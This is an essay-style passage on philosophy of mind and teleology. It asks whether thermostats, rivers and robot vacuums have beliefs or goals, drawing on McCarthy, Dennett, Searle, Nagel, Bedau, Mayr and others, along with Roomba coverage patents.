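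A good assignment of beliefs to a machine is as consistent as possible and includes the obvious consequences of those beliefs. New beliefs should follow from old ones or come from observation or communication, and beliefs should not change too quickly. If the assignment includes goals, the machine should do what it believes will achieve them. The machine's assertions should be among its beliefs, unless we think it is lying. If two assignments explain the machine's behaviour equally well, we should prefer the one with fewer beliefs.

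The thermostat's three beliefs do well by these standards. It never holds two of them at once, it gets them by observation, and it acts on them in a way that serves its goal. It doesn't reason, so the consequences of its beliefs raise no problem. A stone that doesn't change or do anything has no behavior for beliefs to explain, so the most economical assignment gives it none, and the same applies to the lectern.

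The same machine can have more than one good assignment of beliefs. Instead of the three beliefs, we could give the thermostat one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it ought to be, which would be better if we wanted to allow for a faulty thermometer. McCarthy therefore says that a machine believes something only if all the reasonably good assignments agree that it does. Here they can agree, because a thermostat that believes the room is at 18 degrees and ought to be at 20 should also believe the obvious consequence, that the room is too cold.

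One weakness of the economy rule is that it only compares assignments of beliefs with each other. It excludes beliefs for the stone because the stone does nothing. A thermostat does something, so an empty assignment won't account for its behavior. We can still explain that behavior without beliefs, by describing a bending strip and a switch. McCarthy concedes that we could manage with this description, but he has no rule for preferring it.

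He adds that complexity is not mainly what matters, since cars are more complex than thermostats but it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them. He doesn't explain why, but the 1943 paper suggests an answer. An ordinary car of the time had many parts, but only the driver compared where the car was going with where it ought to go. Cruise control makes one such comparison, between the actual speed and a set one, and it is natural to say that a car with cruise control is trying to stay at 60.

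### A stuck valve and a cut wire

McCarthy's best evidence that talking about thermostats' beliefs can be useful comes from his own house. Thermostats upstairs and downstairs signalled a central system to let hot water into each part of the house, and another thermostat controlled the boiler that heated the water. One day it was too hot upstairs. McCarthy asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the boiler's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. The system had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck.

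Each of these explanations directs the plumber to a different part. We already distinguish between people who are wrong about the temperature and people who are right but can't change it. However, we could make the same distinction here by saying that either a sensor gave a false reading or a valve jammed. This uses only the design stance, and it is probably how the plumber thought about it.

McCarthy is careful not to say that the system knew it couldn't shut off the water, because we have no reason to think it did. It kept sending hot water upstairs until the household worked around the problem by turning everything off, letting the whole house cool down, and then warming both floors together. The system was physically capable of doing this, but had neither "the knowledge" nor "the will". He thought a better system would know whether its actions had succeeded, report its failures and adapt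 to them.

He also asks whether a thermostat still knows when the room is too cold if its wires to the boiler have been cut. He would like to say that it does, because this would help us repair it. Its strip still bends with the temperature, so only the connection needs fixing.

But an ordinary dial thermometer may contain the same kind of strip, bending in the same way, and it controls nothing either. If the disconnected thermostat knows that the room is too cold and the thermometer doesn't, the difference can't be in what they are doing now. McCarthy says we are entitled to think of the disconnected device as a broken control system and not just a collection of parts. That is reasonable, but it counts as broken because somebody built and installed it to control a boiler. In this case at least, the knowledge we ascribe to the device depends on people's purposes.

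### Giving the thermostat eyes and ears

Dennett, "going along with the gag", first grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, more than McCarthy did. They include beliefs about whether the boiler is on and what to do if it wants the room warmer. He then withdraws most of these because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. McCarthy had also said that a thermostat needn't understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" is part of our language, not of the device.

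If someone connected the same control mechanism to a different sensor and output, it would regulate the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett concludes that we should describe the mechanism's beliefs with blanks, such as F, which stands for "warm" in a house. It can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K.

The thermostat's goal must also depend on what the mechanism is wired to. The mechanism acts to close the gap between its setting and its sensor's reading, so the goal could be to keep a room at 20 degrees or to keep a tank two-thirds full.

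Dennett then fills in the blanks by adding to the device. First he gives it more ways to learn the temperature. It gets an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. It also gets some facts about geography, so that it can work out that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December. Then he gives it more to do. It chooses the boiler's fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer, and checks the draught-proofing round the doors.

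Each addition makes the device's insides more complicated and gives every belief-like state more uses. At first, the state that stood for "too cold" only closed a switch. Now images, sounds or stored information about Canadian winters can produce that state, and the device can use it to draw further conclusions about fuel and draughts. The device also becomes harder to use for anything else. It couldn't control a water tank, for example, because a tank has no shivering occupants or draughty doors. Eventually there is practically only one way to interpret its states, though Dennett grants that in principle there will always be others. At that point we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room.

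A thermostat's beliefs are about the boiler it is attached to, whether the thermostat is simple or has richer senses. If someone moved its wires to a tank, a simple thermostat would not register the change, but a device with rich enough senses would go into a different state. Dennett points out that even people have limits of this kind. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a planet is exactly like Earth except for some difference that we can't detect, such as the chemical composition of what its inhabitants call water. If you swapped places with your double there, you would not notice.

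Dennett concludes that there is "no magic moment" between a simple thermostat and a system that really represents the world around it. The thermostat's representation is minimally demanding, those of fancier thermostats and household robots are more demanding, and ours are more demanding still. The differences are of degree, but they are so great that understanding how a thermostat works inside helps us very little in understanding how a person does.

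This argument is more persuasive about the top of the scale than the bottom. If the additions leave only one sensible interpretation, it is hard to see what else the device would need for its states to be about heat, unless, as Searle holds, it needs a kind of intentionality that no such addition could supply. But the lack of a magic moment doesn't show that the simple thermostat already has a little of what we have, just as the lack of one between noon and midnight doesn't make noon slightly dark. Dennett needs a reason to think the scale starts below the thermostat. His own test doesn't supply one, because it requires many reliable predictions, and we can make only a few about the thermostat. Anyone who knows what a thermostat is for could make those from the design stance.

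### Zero, one and two

McCarthy (1979) thought Dennett was too strict. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, he suggests that some things might have beliefs without goals, and that Dennett insists on a complete set of both to convince sceptics. McCarthy compares this to starting the number system at 2 to persuade people that numbers are useful. He puts the thermostat at level 1 of intentionality, or perhaps 2. He agrees that repairmen use a mixture of the design and physical stances, but says that what other people know about their heating is often easiest to express in terms of beliefs and wants.

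A few years later, McCarthy (1983) drew the comparison again to defend a company that had written that the thermostat in its electric blanket "thinks". He explains that mathematicians include zero and one because the number system makes better sense with them, even though you can't count things you don't have and don't need to count a single thing.

The comparison with zero is good up to a point. Zero obeys the same laws of addition as every other number, even though adding it changes nothing. Similarly, the rule that a thing does what it believes will achieve its goals applies to the thermostat. So does the rule that it draws the obvious consequences of its beliefs, though a thermostat has almost none to draw. A theory of belief that covered both thermostats and people might well be simpler than one that had to say where belief begins.

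But mathematicians don't always include the simplest case. They don't count 1 as prime, although it is divisible only by itself and 1, because then it would no longer be true that every larger whole number has just one set of prime factors. Whether we count the thermostat's states as beliefs should likewise depend on whether doing so gives us a better theory. Even if it does, we would have a reason to classify the states that way but would learn nothing new about the thermostat.

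### "The hunk of metal on the wall"

The best-known attack on this view is Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which argues that running a computer program is never enough to produce understanding. Searle says that McCarthy asks us to accept that "the hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in exactly the same sense as our husbands, wives and children. In a later passage, which Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reproduces, Searle recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy replied that it had three, which were that the room was too hot, that it was too cold, and that it was just right.

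Searle says outright that he is asserting his main point without argument, and he does not claim to refute McCarthy. He holds that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory that implies otherwise is false. He also says we talk as if thermostats had beliefs because our tools are extensions of our own purposes.

Anyone who doesn't already share Searle's starting point can reject it. But he also gives a reason for wanting to deny that thermostats have beliefs. He says we hoped a science of the mind would explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. If thermostats, telephones, adding machines and light switches all have beliefs, then "the mind is everywhere" and the science can't explain the difference.

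In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) replies that he never said all machines have beliefs. He says we should ascribe beliefs to a system only if somebody's knowledge about it is best expressed that way, and only if the beliefs satisfy criteria like those he had proposed. His original claim was about most machines capable of solving problems, and Searle did stretch it to cover most of the machines in the room. A light switch observes nothing and has no goal, so ascribing beliefs to it would add nothing to saying whether it is up or down. McCarthy can therefore distinguish machines that warrant talk of beliefs from those that don't, though he doesn't draw the line where Searle wants it.

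McCarthy gives a child as an example of somebody whose knowledge is best expressed this way. We might tell the child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the heating. This explanation draws on what the child already understands about people. It also correctly implies that the room itself may be freezing, and that the trick will stop working when the thermostat cools down. An adult could say instead that the candle warms the sensor but not the room, without leaving anything out. So the example shows that talking about a thermostat's beliefs is useful to some people. Searle can accept this, since he also thinks we find such talk natural.

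Searle also challenges readers to think hard for a minute about what real beliefs would involve. They can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic, rational or superstitious. He says the thermostat is not a candidate for having them. McCarthy had already said that he would not try to meet objections of this sort. He wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, because existing machines have "rather varied little minds", and he rejected the claim that a machine must have one such quality in order to have another. This seems fair, since a clam can be alive without being able to be nervous. Anyone who thinks belief is different would need to argue for it.

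Searle's phrase "exactly the same sense" is easier to defend, because McCarthy's own standard is that an ascription is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as about a person. If I tell you that my aunt believes the room is too cold, you can expect her to put on a cardigan, shut the window, complain, or move nearer the fire, whereas if I tell you that the thermostat believes it, you can expect the boiler to come on. McCarthy could answer that both statements convey that something has registered the cold and will act to reduce it. But then they share only part of their information, and the 1943 paper had already described that part without mentioning beliefs.

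### One sensor and one switch

Bennett's unity condition gives a more precise reason for leaving the thermostat out. A single mechanism links one kind of input to one kind of output. Whenever the strip is cold enough, the switch closes. That covers every case, so there are no separate cases to unify by saying that the thermostat wants the room warmer.

This objection doesn't depend on what thermostats are made of or on the fact that people build them. Bennett thinks the thermostat does show the "bare skeleton" of intentionality, because it does one thing because it wants another and thinks the first will bring about the second. An ordinary vending machine lacks even that. But he thinks Dennett too often writes as if we were free to take the intentional stance towards anything, which "brings thermostats smoothly into the story and makes some people's blood boil". If Dennett adopted the unity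 condition, he could explain why those people are right.

McCarthy has a possible answer. He observed that across all possible thermostats, beliefs vary less than mechanisms. A thermostat with a metal strip and one with an electronic sensor may have no physical part in common, yet on his view both believe that the room is too cold. This belief unifies different thermostats, but Bennett is asking about the different things that one thermostat does. Alarm clocks also work in many different ways, and we can group them by saying that they ring at the set time, without supposing that they want to.

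Dennett thinks there is no sharp line. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) argues that one theorist will see a unifying concept where another sees inflated shorthand for a list of simple automatic responses. An animal that seeks food in many ways might just have many separate mechanisms, each linking one stimulus to one movement. He asks how flexible and sensitive a system has to be before it counts as the real thing, and thinks we will find only better and worse approximations.

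That may be right about animals, but it doesn't show that the thermostat wants anything. Bennett had already accepted that this is a matter of degree, and had pointed out that a thing can still fall below the bottom of the scale. The simple thermostat has only one automatic response, which works in both directions, so there is no long list of responses for the word "wants" to abbreviate.

Bennett and Dennett should, however, agree about the enriched thermostat. It can find out that the room is cold from a sensor, from shivering people, from what someone tells it or from the date, and it can respond by running the boiler, buying fuel or checking the draught-proofing. The inputs have nothing in common as stimuli, and neither do the responses as movements, but each response is a sensible thing to do if you want a warm room. Dennett made his additions so that the device's states could hardly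 be about anything but heat, and the unity condition requires the same additions.

So we can test whether a heating system does more than bare steering by blocking its usual way of controlling the temperature and seeing whether it finds another. When a valve stuck in the system in McCarthy's house, the upstairs rooms could still be cooled by turning off the boiler, but it was the people who thought of that.

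## The river: reaching the sea without steering for it

A river seems to pass this test easily. If a landslide blocks its valley, the water rises behind the debris, flows out at a low point and continues towards the sea, without anyone having to plan the new route. The river seems to do more than McCarthy's heating system did, but whether it does depends on how water responds to a barrier.

### Downhill from wherever it is

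At each place in a river, gravity pulls on the water, the water around it presses on it, and the bed and banks slow it down. Together these forces push it roughly in the direction in which the water's surface slopes down most steeply. The ground a mile ahead makes no difference unless water backs up from there and changes the slope here. A stream will therefore run down a steep gully into a hollow even if a gentler slope beside it leads all the way to the sea. The water doesn't compare routes and pick the easiest, as the phrase "the path of least resistance" suggests. Where a channel forks, water usually goes down both branches, and more of it goes down the one that is steeper, wider or smoother.

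Water that runs into a hollow collects there. Its surface stays almost level as it rises, so it reaches the lowest part of the rim first and spills over there. The water hasn't tried other exits and rejected them, although this can look like a search for the way out. In a dry country, it may never get out. The River Jordan ends in the Dead Sea, where the water evaporates before it can rise to the rim.

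Imagine a strip of ground made of six squares, with heights of 9, 7, 5, 6, 3 and 0 metres from left to right. The 0-metre square is the sea. To the left of the 9-metre square, the ground slopes down to somewhere else. A spring on the right-hand edge of the 9-metre square supplies enough water each hour to fill one square to a depth of one metre, and none of it evaporates or soaks away.

The water runs from the 9-metre square to the 7-metre square and then to the 5-metre square, where it stops because the squares on both sides are higher. After an hour the pool has risen to 6 metres. The water then spills over the 6-metre square, runs down to the 3-metre square and reaches the sea.

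Suppose somebody builds a wall on the 6 that raises it to 8 metres. The pool then has to rise to 8 metres, which also floods the 7. That takes three hours' worth of water above the 5 and one hour's worth above the 7, so the water gets over the wall after four hours and runs to the sea as before. If the top of the wall is at 10 metres instead, the pool reaches the top of the 9 first, after six hours, and spills to the left.

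| Height of the wall | Hours until the pool overflows | Where the water goes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | To the sea |
| 8 | 4 | To the sea |
| 10 | 6 | Left, away from the sea |

In all three cases, the water ran downhill, filled the hollow and left by the lowest part of the rim. We can predict all three results from that rule without considering the sea. Someone who saw only the first two cases might say that the water was trying to reach the sea and that the higher wall merely delayed it, but in the third case the water needed to rise just one more metre to get there, and it went the other way.

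In 1905 the Colorado River broke through a badly protected irrigation cut. For most of the next two years, nearly all of it ran into the Salton Sink, a dry basin in California more than 80 metres below sea level, instead of into the Gulf of California. The lake it made is still there. The river went back to the Gulf only after a railway company dumped enough rock to close the breach.

### A marble in a bowl

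The water in the toy valley nevertheless shows both of Nagel's signs of goal-directedness. It has plasticity, because it reaches the sea whether we pour it on the 7, the 5 or the 3. It also appears to have persistence, because when we raise the wall to 8, the pool deepens until the water gets over. The wall of 10 stops the water, but this doesn't exclude the river, because Nagel required persistence only within limits. Without those limits, his test would also exclude a thermostat whose weak boiler can't keep a house warm in a hard frost.

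The thermostat and the river fail differently. The boiler keeps running during the frost and brings the room up to 20 degrees when the weather improves. Once the river's water has spilled to the left, nothing about it is still directed at the sea. But Nagel's two signs don't capture this difference, because they concern how a system reaches its end state, not what it does when it can't.

The philosopher Mark Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Many things settle into a state and return to it when disturbed. A marble rolls back to the bottom of its bowl, and a pendulum comes to rest again after a gust of wind. Nagel admitted that if all such things were goal-directed, nearly every process would be, and the term would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that we would also attribute the wrong goal to a faulty system. When the valve stuck in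 McCarthy's house, for instance, we would have to say the heating had acquired the goal of making it too hot upstairs.

Bedau also rejects the suggestion that such a system has a goal only if people take an interest in where it settles. Many undiscovered living things presumably have goals, although nobody takes an interest in them. And caring very much whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't give the marble a goal.

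### Variables that could have been otherwise

Nagel tried to exclude the marble by adding a condition that Okasha traces to Gerd Sommerhoff's 1950 work on biology. The variables that govern a goal-directed process must be "orthogonal", or independent, meaning that at any given moment each could have any value, within limits, regardless of the values of the others.

The marble's two variables are its distance from the centre of the bowl and the force pushing it back. In a spherical bowl of radius R, the force on a marble at a small distance x from the centre is about x/R times its weight. If R is 20 centimetres, the force is a tenth of the marble's weight at 2 centimetres and a fifth at 4. The marble's position completely determines the force.

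For a thermostat, the variables are the room's temperature and the boiler's output. A room can be at 15 degrees with the boiler off, or at 25 with the boiler on. Neither combination would break a law of nature, and normally only the wiring prevents them. So the condition seems to include the thermostat and exclude the marble, as Nagel wanted.

But when a thermostat is working, the temperature and the boiler are not independent, because the device is meant to connect them. As Bedau explains, if we require whatever disturbs a system to be independent of whatever corrects the disturbance, we exclude most systems that really are goal-directed.

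Nagel therefore revised the condition to require that the variables be independent apart from any connection that the system itself makes between them. His example was the Watt governor, whose spinning arms swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up and reduce its supply of steam. If we disconnect the governor from the engine, the engine can run at any speed with the arms in any position. Nagel says that if a law of nature connected the speed to the position, we could no longer call the system goal-directed.

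Bedau replies that we can take the bowl apart too. If we slice off its sides, nothing pushes the marble back when we move it. The connection between moving the marble and its return therefore depends on the bowl as well as the laws of nature, so the marble passes the revised test.

Nagel could answer that these cases are not quite alike. If we cut a thermostat's wires, we still have a boiler that can heat the room at any temperature. If we slice the sides off the bowl, we remove the restoring force itself instead of disconnecting it from the marble's position. This reply seems fair for the marble, but it doesn't help with the river. In the toy valley, a wall of 8 metres is compatible with a pool at any level from 5 metres to 8. The pool rises to the top of the wall only because the valley holds water. A drain in the valley floor could break this connection, and the pool could then stand at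 any level below the top. So the wall's height and the pool's level are independent in just the way Nagel asked for, even though the water isn't trying to reach the sea.

Other versions of the condition also fail. If we require at least two independent variables, a pendulum passes when Bedau hangs it from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. If we require two independent restoring forces, it passes when he gives it a steel bob and puts a magnet underneath. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude Nagel's own example of the water in the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles both respond to the blood, not to each other.

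The marble's simplicity doesn't explain why it lacks a goal. Bedau describes an absurd contraption of linked pendulums, a balloon and an electromagnet that gets its power from a waterfall. The temperature inside depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The contraption is very complicated but has no more of a goal than the marble. A real river is complicated too, since its flow depends on rain, melting snow, wind, tides and fallen trees.

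### Does it do anybody any good?

Bedau thinks a marble rolling in a bowl has no goal because its behavior benefits nothing, not because it is too simple. If an animal kept its balance with an organ shaped like a marble in a bowl, the marble would roll exactly as before, but it would be part of a goal-directed system because balance is good for the animal. Something similar happens when a person uses a marble and bowl to check that a surface is steady. Water running downhill may happen to benefit someone, but it doesn't have to benefit anything.

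Bedau is wise to claim only that value is at least part of what is missing. A river that waters fields and carries ships does people a lot of good, but it doesn't have the goal of doing so. If farmers divert it into a ditch, they are the ones who have the goal of watering the crops.

A system also probably doesn't need to do any good to have a goal. A thermostat in an abandoned house may keep the rooms at 20 degrees for months without benefiting anyone. Bedau could reply that somebody installed it for people's benefit, but then its goal would depend on its history and not on any good it is doing now.

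### Gravity and the dial

Mayr excludes rivers differently, by looking at what causes a process to end where it does. In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) complains that if we call a process teleological whenever it keeps heading towards an end point under varying conditions, we must also call a river teleological "because it flows into the ocean". For Mayr, processes like a river's flow have end points but not goals. He calls them "teleomatic", meaning that they reach their end automatically, through natural laws such as gravity. They stop when they run out of potential, as a piece of hot iron does when it has cooled, or when something gets in the way, as when a falling stone hits the ground.

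In *Changing ideologies*, an interview recorded in 1997, Mayr says that a red-hot piece of iron brought into a room eventually reaches room temperature. If a thermostat in the room is set to 20 degrees, both the iron and the air may end up at 20. But if we carry the iron into a room at 15 degrees, it cools to 15, whereas if we move the thermostat to a colder house, it still turns on the boiler to bring the rooms up to 20. A river is like the iron, because its surroundings determine where its water ends up.

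According to Mayr, a truly goal-directed process is guided by a program, meaning coded or prearranged information that leads the process to an end. The program exists before the process begins, so the future doesn't have to cause the present. Mayr was thinking mainly of genetic programs, and by 1992 he regarded human artefacts as only analogues of goal-directed things.

Nagel objected that if Mayr excludes processes for being automatic, he must also exclude the workings of a clock, which Okasha says Mayr wanted to include. The wheels of a clock obey the laws of physics as strictly as a river does. Hulswit (1996), in *Teleology*, makes the same objection by quoting Mayr's description of processes that follow a program as "strictly causal and mechanistic". Mayr also said that external forces direct the processes he wanted to exclude. But Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, points out that the genetic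 code that regulates bone growth is not clearly internal to the growth process either.

These objections show that "automatic" and "external" don't distinguish a river from a salmon, since the salmon's muscles obey physical laws too. Mayr's better answer is that laws are general and programs are specific. Every lump of uranium decays according to the same law, but two thermostats of the same make can hold identical rooms at different temperatures, and we have to look at their dials to know what those temperatures will be.

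A critic could reply that to know where a river will go, we also need more than the laws of physics. We need the shape of the ground, which is different for every valley, so perhaps the valley is the river's program. Hulswit makes a related argument that Mayr's definition of a program fits a law of nature perfectly well if we leave out the phrase "coded or prearranged information", which he finds obscure.

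Mayr's definition requires a program to contain both a blueprint of the goal and instructions for using it. We can change a thermostat's target temperature by turning the dial, without touching the boiler or the pipes. But to send a river somewhere else, we have to move earth along its route, because nothing in the valley specifies the destination separately from the route.

This doesn't rescue all of Mayr's theory. Okasha thinks the idea of a genetic program is at best a metaphor, because what genes do depends heavily on their surroundings. Nagel also argued that a program isn't enough to make a process goal-directed, since the knee-jerk reflex is programmed but has no goal. Mayr replied that some reflexes, such as blinking, serve an end, and that the knee jerk may be just an irrelevant property of certain nerves. But if the knee jerk is just that, Mayr must either deny that it is programmed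 or admit that a program can run without a goal.

Patrick Suppes's *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* quotes Nagel recalling that before Newton, when physicists believed in "natural places", they regarded even falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. The American philosopher Charles Peirce still thought this was partly right. Hulswit quotes his remark that one might call the law of gravity a final cause, since it "destines things ultimately to approach the centre of the earth". Even if we accept this, the river's goal is the centre of the earth, and the sea is only where the water is stopped on the way.

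### Iron filings, bubbles and Romeo

The psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), proposed a test that resembles the wall in the toy valley. Iron filings fly to a magnet as directly as Romeo goes to Juliet. But if we cover the magnet with a card, the filings press against the card and stay there. If somebody builds a wall between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo climbs over it or finds some other way round. His end is fixed and he changes his path as often as he needs to reach it, whereas the filings' path is fixed and circumstances determine whether it takes them to the magnet.

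James compares air bubbles with a frog. Both rise to the surface of a jar of water. If we put an upturned jar over them, the bubbles stay pressed against its top, but the frog explores until it finds a way down, under the rim and up again. James concluded that pursuing ends and choosing the means to them are the marks of a mind.

Running water seems to fall between the filings and Romeo, because it often gets past the wall. It may even travel a long way in the wrong direction. The River Niger rises only about 150 miles from the Atlantic, flows inland towards the Sahara, and reaches the sea after some 2,600 miles. On a map, its route looks like the frog's detour.

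The frog, however, swims down even though it needs to go up, giving up some of what it wants in order to get more of it later. Water would do the equivalent if it climbed a hill because the ground was lower on the far side. Even where the Niger flows away from the sea, it runs downhill. In the toy valley, Romeo would have climbed the last metre of the wall, but the water went left because left was downhill at that point.

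By Peirce's definition, which Hulswit also quotes, a process tends to an end if an independent line of causation will bring about the result when something prevents one "line of mechanical causation" from doing so. Romeo could reach Juliet by climbing a wall or by bribing a servant to open a gate, and these are independent in this sense. But when a pool rises behind a wall and spills over, the water moves because of its weight, just as it did when it ran down the slope, and it has no other way to reach the sea if its weight doesn't take it there.

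In *Intentions*, a page of *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, starts with a ball rolling down a slope. The ball seems to try to get round whatever lies in its path, but we know that it isn't trying and that the impression is only in our minds. He compares it with Builder, a simple agent that stacks blocks. If we knock down Builder's tower, it builds another. But it only keeps finding blocks and putting them on top of other blocks, so in his view it is not so different from the ball. To have a goal, a thing needs both this persistence and some image or description of the state it wants. Minsky calls a mechanism with both a difference-engine, because it keeps working until there is no difference between the actual state and the description.

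Minsky complicates this by citing the eighteenth-century physicist Jean Le Rond d'Alembert, who showed that we can predict a rolling ball perfectly by treating it as a difference-engine that aims to lower its energy. Minsky therefore thinks it is futile to ask whether such things "really" want anything. In his view, we should talk of goals wherever this gives us a simple description.

D'Alembert's description works, and it would work for a river too, but it doesn't give the river the goal of reaching the sea. Water loses energy whether it runs into the hollow at 5, spills over the wall towards the sea, or spills to the left. If its goal is to reduce its energy, it has never failed, whether or not it reached the sea. This goal also differs from a thermostat's setting, because nothing in the water represents a lower energy for it to compare with the energy it has. Minsky may be right that we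 are free to call this a goal, but doing so only restates the physics, and by his own requirement of an image or description, the ball still differs from a machine that contains one.

### Where the Mississippi wants to go

Engineers who know all this still talk about what rivers want. Their favourite example is probably the Mississippi. In Louisiana, well above New Orleans, a branch called the Atchafalaya leaves the main river and reaches the Gulf of Mexico in about 140 miles, while the main channel takes more than 300. People who work on the river often say that it wants to go down the Atchafalaya.

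The main river and the shorter route fall from the same height to the same sea. The shorter route is less than half as long, so it is on average more than twice as steep. Water runs faster down a steeper channel and scours it deeper and wider, so the channel can carry more water, which scours it further. Meanwhile, the main river drops mud and sand at its mouth, which makes its route longer and flatter. The Mississippi has changed its lower course several times in the last few thousand years for this reason.

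In the nineteenth century, people cleared an enormous logjam from the Atchafalaya, and its share of the Mississippi's water grew. By the 1950s it was taking nearly a third, and geologists warned that it would soon take most of the river. That would have left New Orleans and the industry along the old channel without their supply of fresh water. Since 1963 the US Army Corps of Engineers has used gates and dams to hold the Atchafalaya's share at about 30 per cent of the combined flow of the Mississippi and the Red River. In 1973 a flood scoured a large hole beneath one of these structures and nearly destroyed it.

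"The river wants to go down the Atchafalaya" correctly predicts what would happen if the structures failed. People who know nothing about hydraulics can also learn from it that the job will never be finished. Some of this talk may not be meant as an explanation. Hennig observes that we describe nearly every process by where it is heading, and that we can say something is falling over without implying that lying on the ground is what makes it fall.

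But "the Atchafalaya is steeper" is as short as saying what the river wants, and it lets us predict more. Engineers who measure the slope and the channel can estimate how much water will go each way and how fast the bed will wear, which they couldn't do from what the river wants. If the river simply wanted the shortest way to the sea, we would have expected it to move as soon as there was one, but for centuries the Atchafalaya was choked with logs and carried a small part of the flow. If the whole river did move, it would build out the coast at its new mouth, gradually making that route longer and flatter too. Someone would eventually say that the river wanted to go somewhere else, but they would have to measure the slopes first to know where. The electrician's explanation of lightning had the same weakness, since we could tell what the lightning wanted only from what we already knew about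 conductors.

Saying that the river wants something would add to our account of it if the river behaved like an opponent. An army trying to get past the same structures would look for the weakest gate and try another if the engineers strengthened it. The river presses on every gate according to the depth of the water and wears away the bed wherever the current is strong enough, whether or not this brings it closer to breaking through. The engineers still have to find the weak points in their structures, but they have no need to keep them secret.

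## The robot vacuum: what it has that the river lacks

A stream flows around a boulder and continues downhill. A robot vacuum also gets around a chair leg, but that isn't obviously better evidence of a goal. Whether the vacuum has one depends largely on the model. The first Roombas wandered over the floor by fixed rules, while many later models keep a record of what they have left to clean.

### Bump, turn and carry on

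The American company iRobot launched the Roomba in 2002. Jones (2020), one of its inventors, explains in *Don't Fear the Robot* that equipment for working out the robot's position would have added over $1,000 to its cost, so it had to clean the floor without tracking its position. At its simplest, the program needs just two parts, Cruise and Escape. Cruise constantly sends the motors a command to drive forward. Escape does nothing until the front bumper hits something, and then spins the robot away from the side that was hit. When both send commands at once, Escape takes priority. Given enough time, these rules take the robot over the whole floor, though people who watch it tend to imagine much more elaborate plans.

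Jones and Mass (2004) patented a fuller set of rules in *Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot*. The robot first drives in a widening spiral until it hits something. It follows the edge of the obstacle for a few metres, then crosses the room in straight lines, turning in a partly random direction at every bump. After six to fifteen bumps, it follows an edge again.

The robot uses negative feedback to follow a wall. A sensor on its right side detects the wall only at close range. When the wall goes out of range, the robot curves towards it, and when the wall comes back into range, the robot curves away, so it weaves along at a nearly constant distance. If a thermostat and boiler together have the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, then this robot has the goal of staying close to the wall.

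Nothing in the robot does the same for a clean floor. Its working memory of only 256 bytes holds such things as the average distance between bumps, how long and how far the robot has run, and which behaviour is in control, but no record of which parts of the floor it has cleaned. The nearest thing it has to an end not yet reached is its running time. The owner presses a button for a small, medium or large room, which sets how long and how far the robot must run before it shuts off, whether or not the floor is clean.

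Jones and Mass compare a robot that moves at random to gas released in one of several connected chambers. The gas is densest where it started and spreads gradually to the other chambers. Similarly, the robot cleans the area around its starting point thoroughly, but its battery may run out before it reaches the rest. Even in an empty room, it has to run about five times as long as a robot that never covers the same spot twice before we can be confident that it has covered 98 per cent of the floor. A simple calculation shows why. If the robot cleaned spots purely at random, it would still have missed about 37 per cent of the floor after running far enough to cover it once. After running k times as far, it would have missed about e^(−k) of the floor, which doesn't fall to 2 per cent until k is about 4.

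Following walls can help a robot vacuum get from one room to another. In one of Jones and Mass's examples, a narrow passage joins two rooms. A robot that only bounces never leaves the first room during its run, but one that also follows walls reaches the second, because the wall leads into the passage. The engineers could rely on this without giving the robot any representation of the second room.

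### A map with squares left to cover

A later patent, *Methods and systems for complete coverage of a surface*, describes a robot that keeps a map of the floor divided into squares, perhaps 10 centimetres across. It marks each square as unexplored, traversed, occupied, or on an edge. The robot covers one area in parallel lines, back and forth, then searches the map for a "frontier", where squares it has crossed border on unexplored ones, and goes there. After covering the open floor, it follows the outlines of walls and furniture, which may reveal more floor. It stops when it has nothing left to follow or explore, and may then drive to its charger.

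Unlike anything in the early Roomba, the mark "unexplored" stands for a piece of floor that the robot has not yet covered, sends the robot there, and changes once the robot has been there. This robot comes close to being what Minsky called a difference-engine, since its program keeps looking for frontiers until none are left.

Some of these machines also compare routes before they move. The *File History of US6809490* includes patent claims for a cleaner that works out which route to an untreated square takes the least energy. Suppose it could cross two metres of thick rug or five metres of bare wood, and each metre takes four units of energy on rug but only one on wood. The rug route takes eight units and the wood route five, so the robot goes the longer way. To choose, it has to add up the energy for each whole route before it sets off. Water also loses energy as it flows down a valley,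 but in the toy valley it ran downhill from wherever it was.

The vacuum's goal can even survive an interruption. The patent *Intelligent cleaning robot* describes a robot that estimates how much charge it needs to reach its dock and turns back while it still has enough. According to iRobot's *i Series Navigation Overview*, a Roomba 900 that returns with a low battery charges for 90 minutes, then resumes if there is more to clean. A river behind a closed gate also flows again when someone opens the gate, because the water has been pressing on it the whole time. The uncleaned floor exerts no force on a docked vacuum, which goes out again only because of the stored record.

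We can make some useful predictions about the vacuum by asking what it wants. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) gives the example of a vacuum that turns towards the kitchen when its battery light comes on. If we suppose that it wants to recharge and believes its dock is in the kitchen, we will expect it to go straight there. If we remember leaving a bin in front of the dock, we will move the bin. Datteri adds that we can make this kind of prediction without attributing a desire to the vacuum. The psychologist John Anderson developed a method of predicting a system's behaviour by working out the best way to achieve its goal, given its surroundings and limitations, without assuming any mental states.

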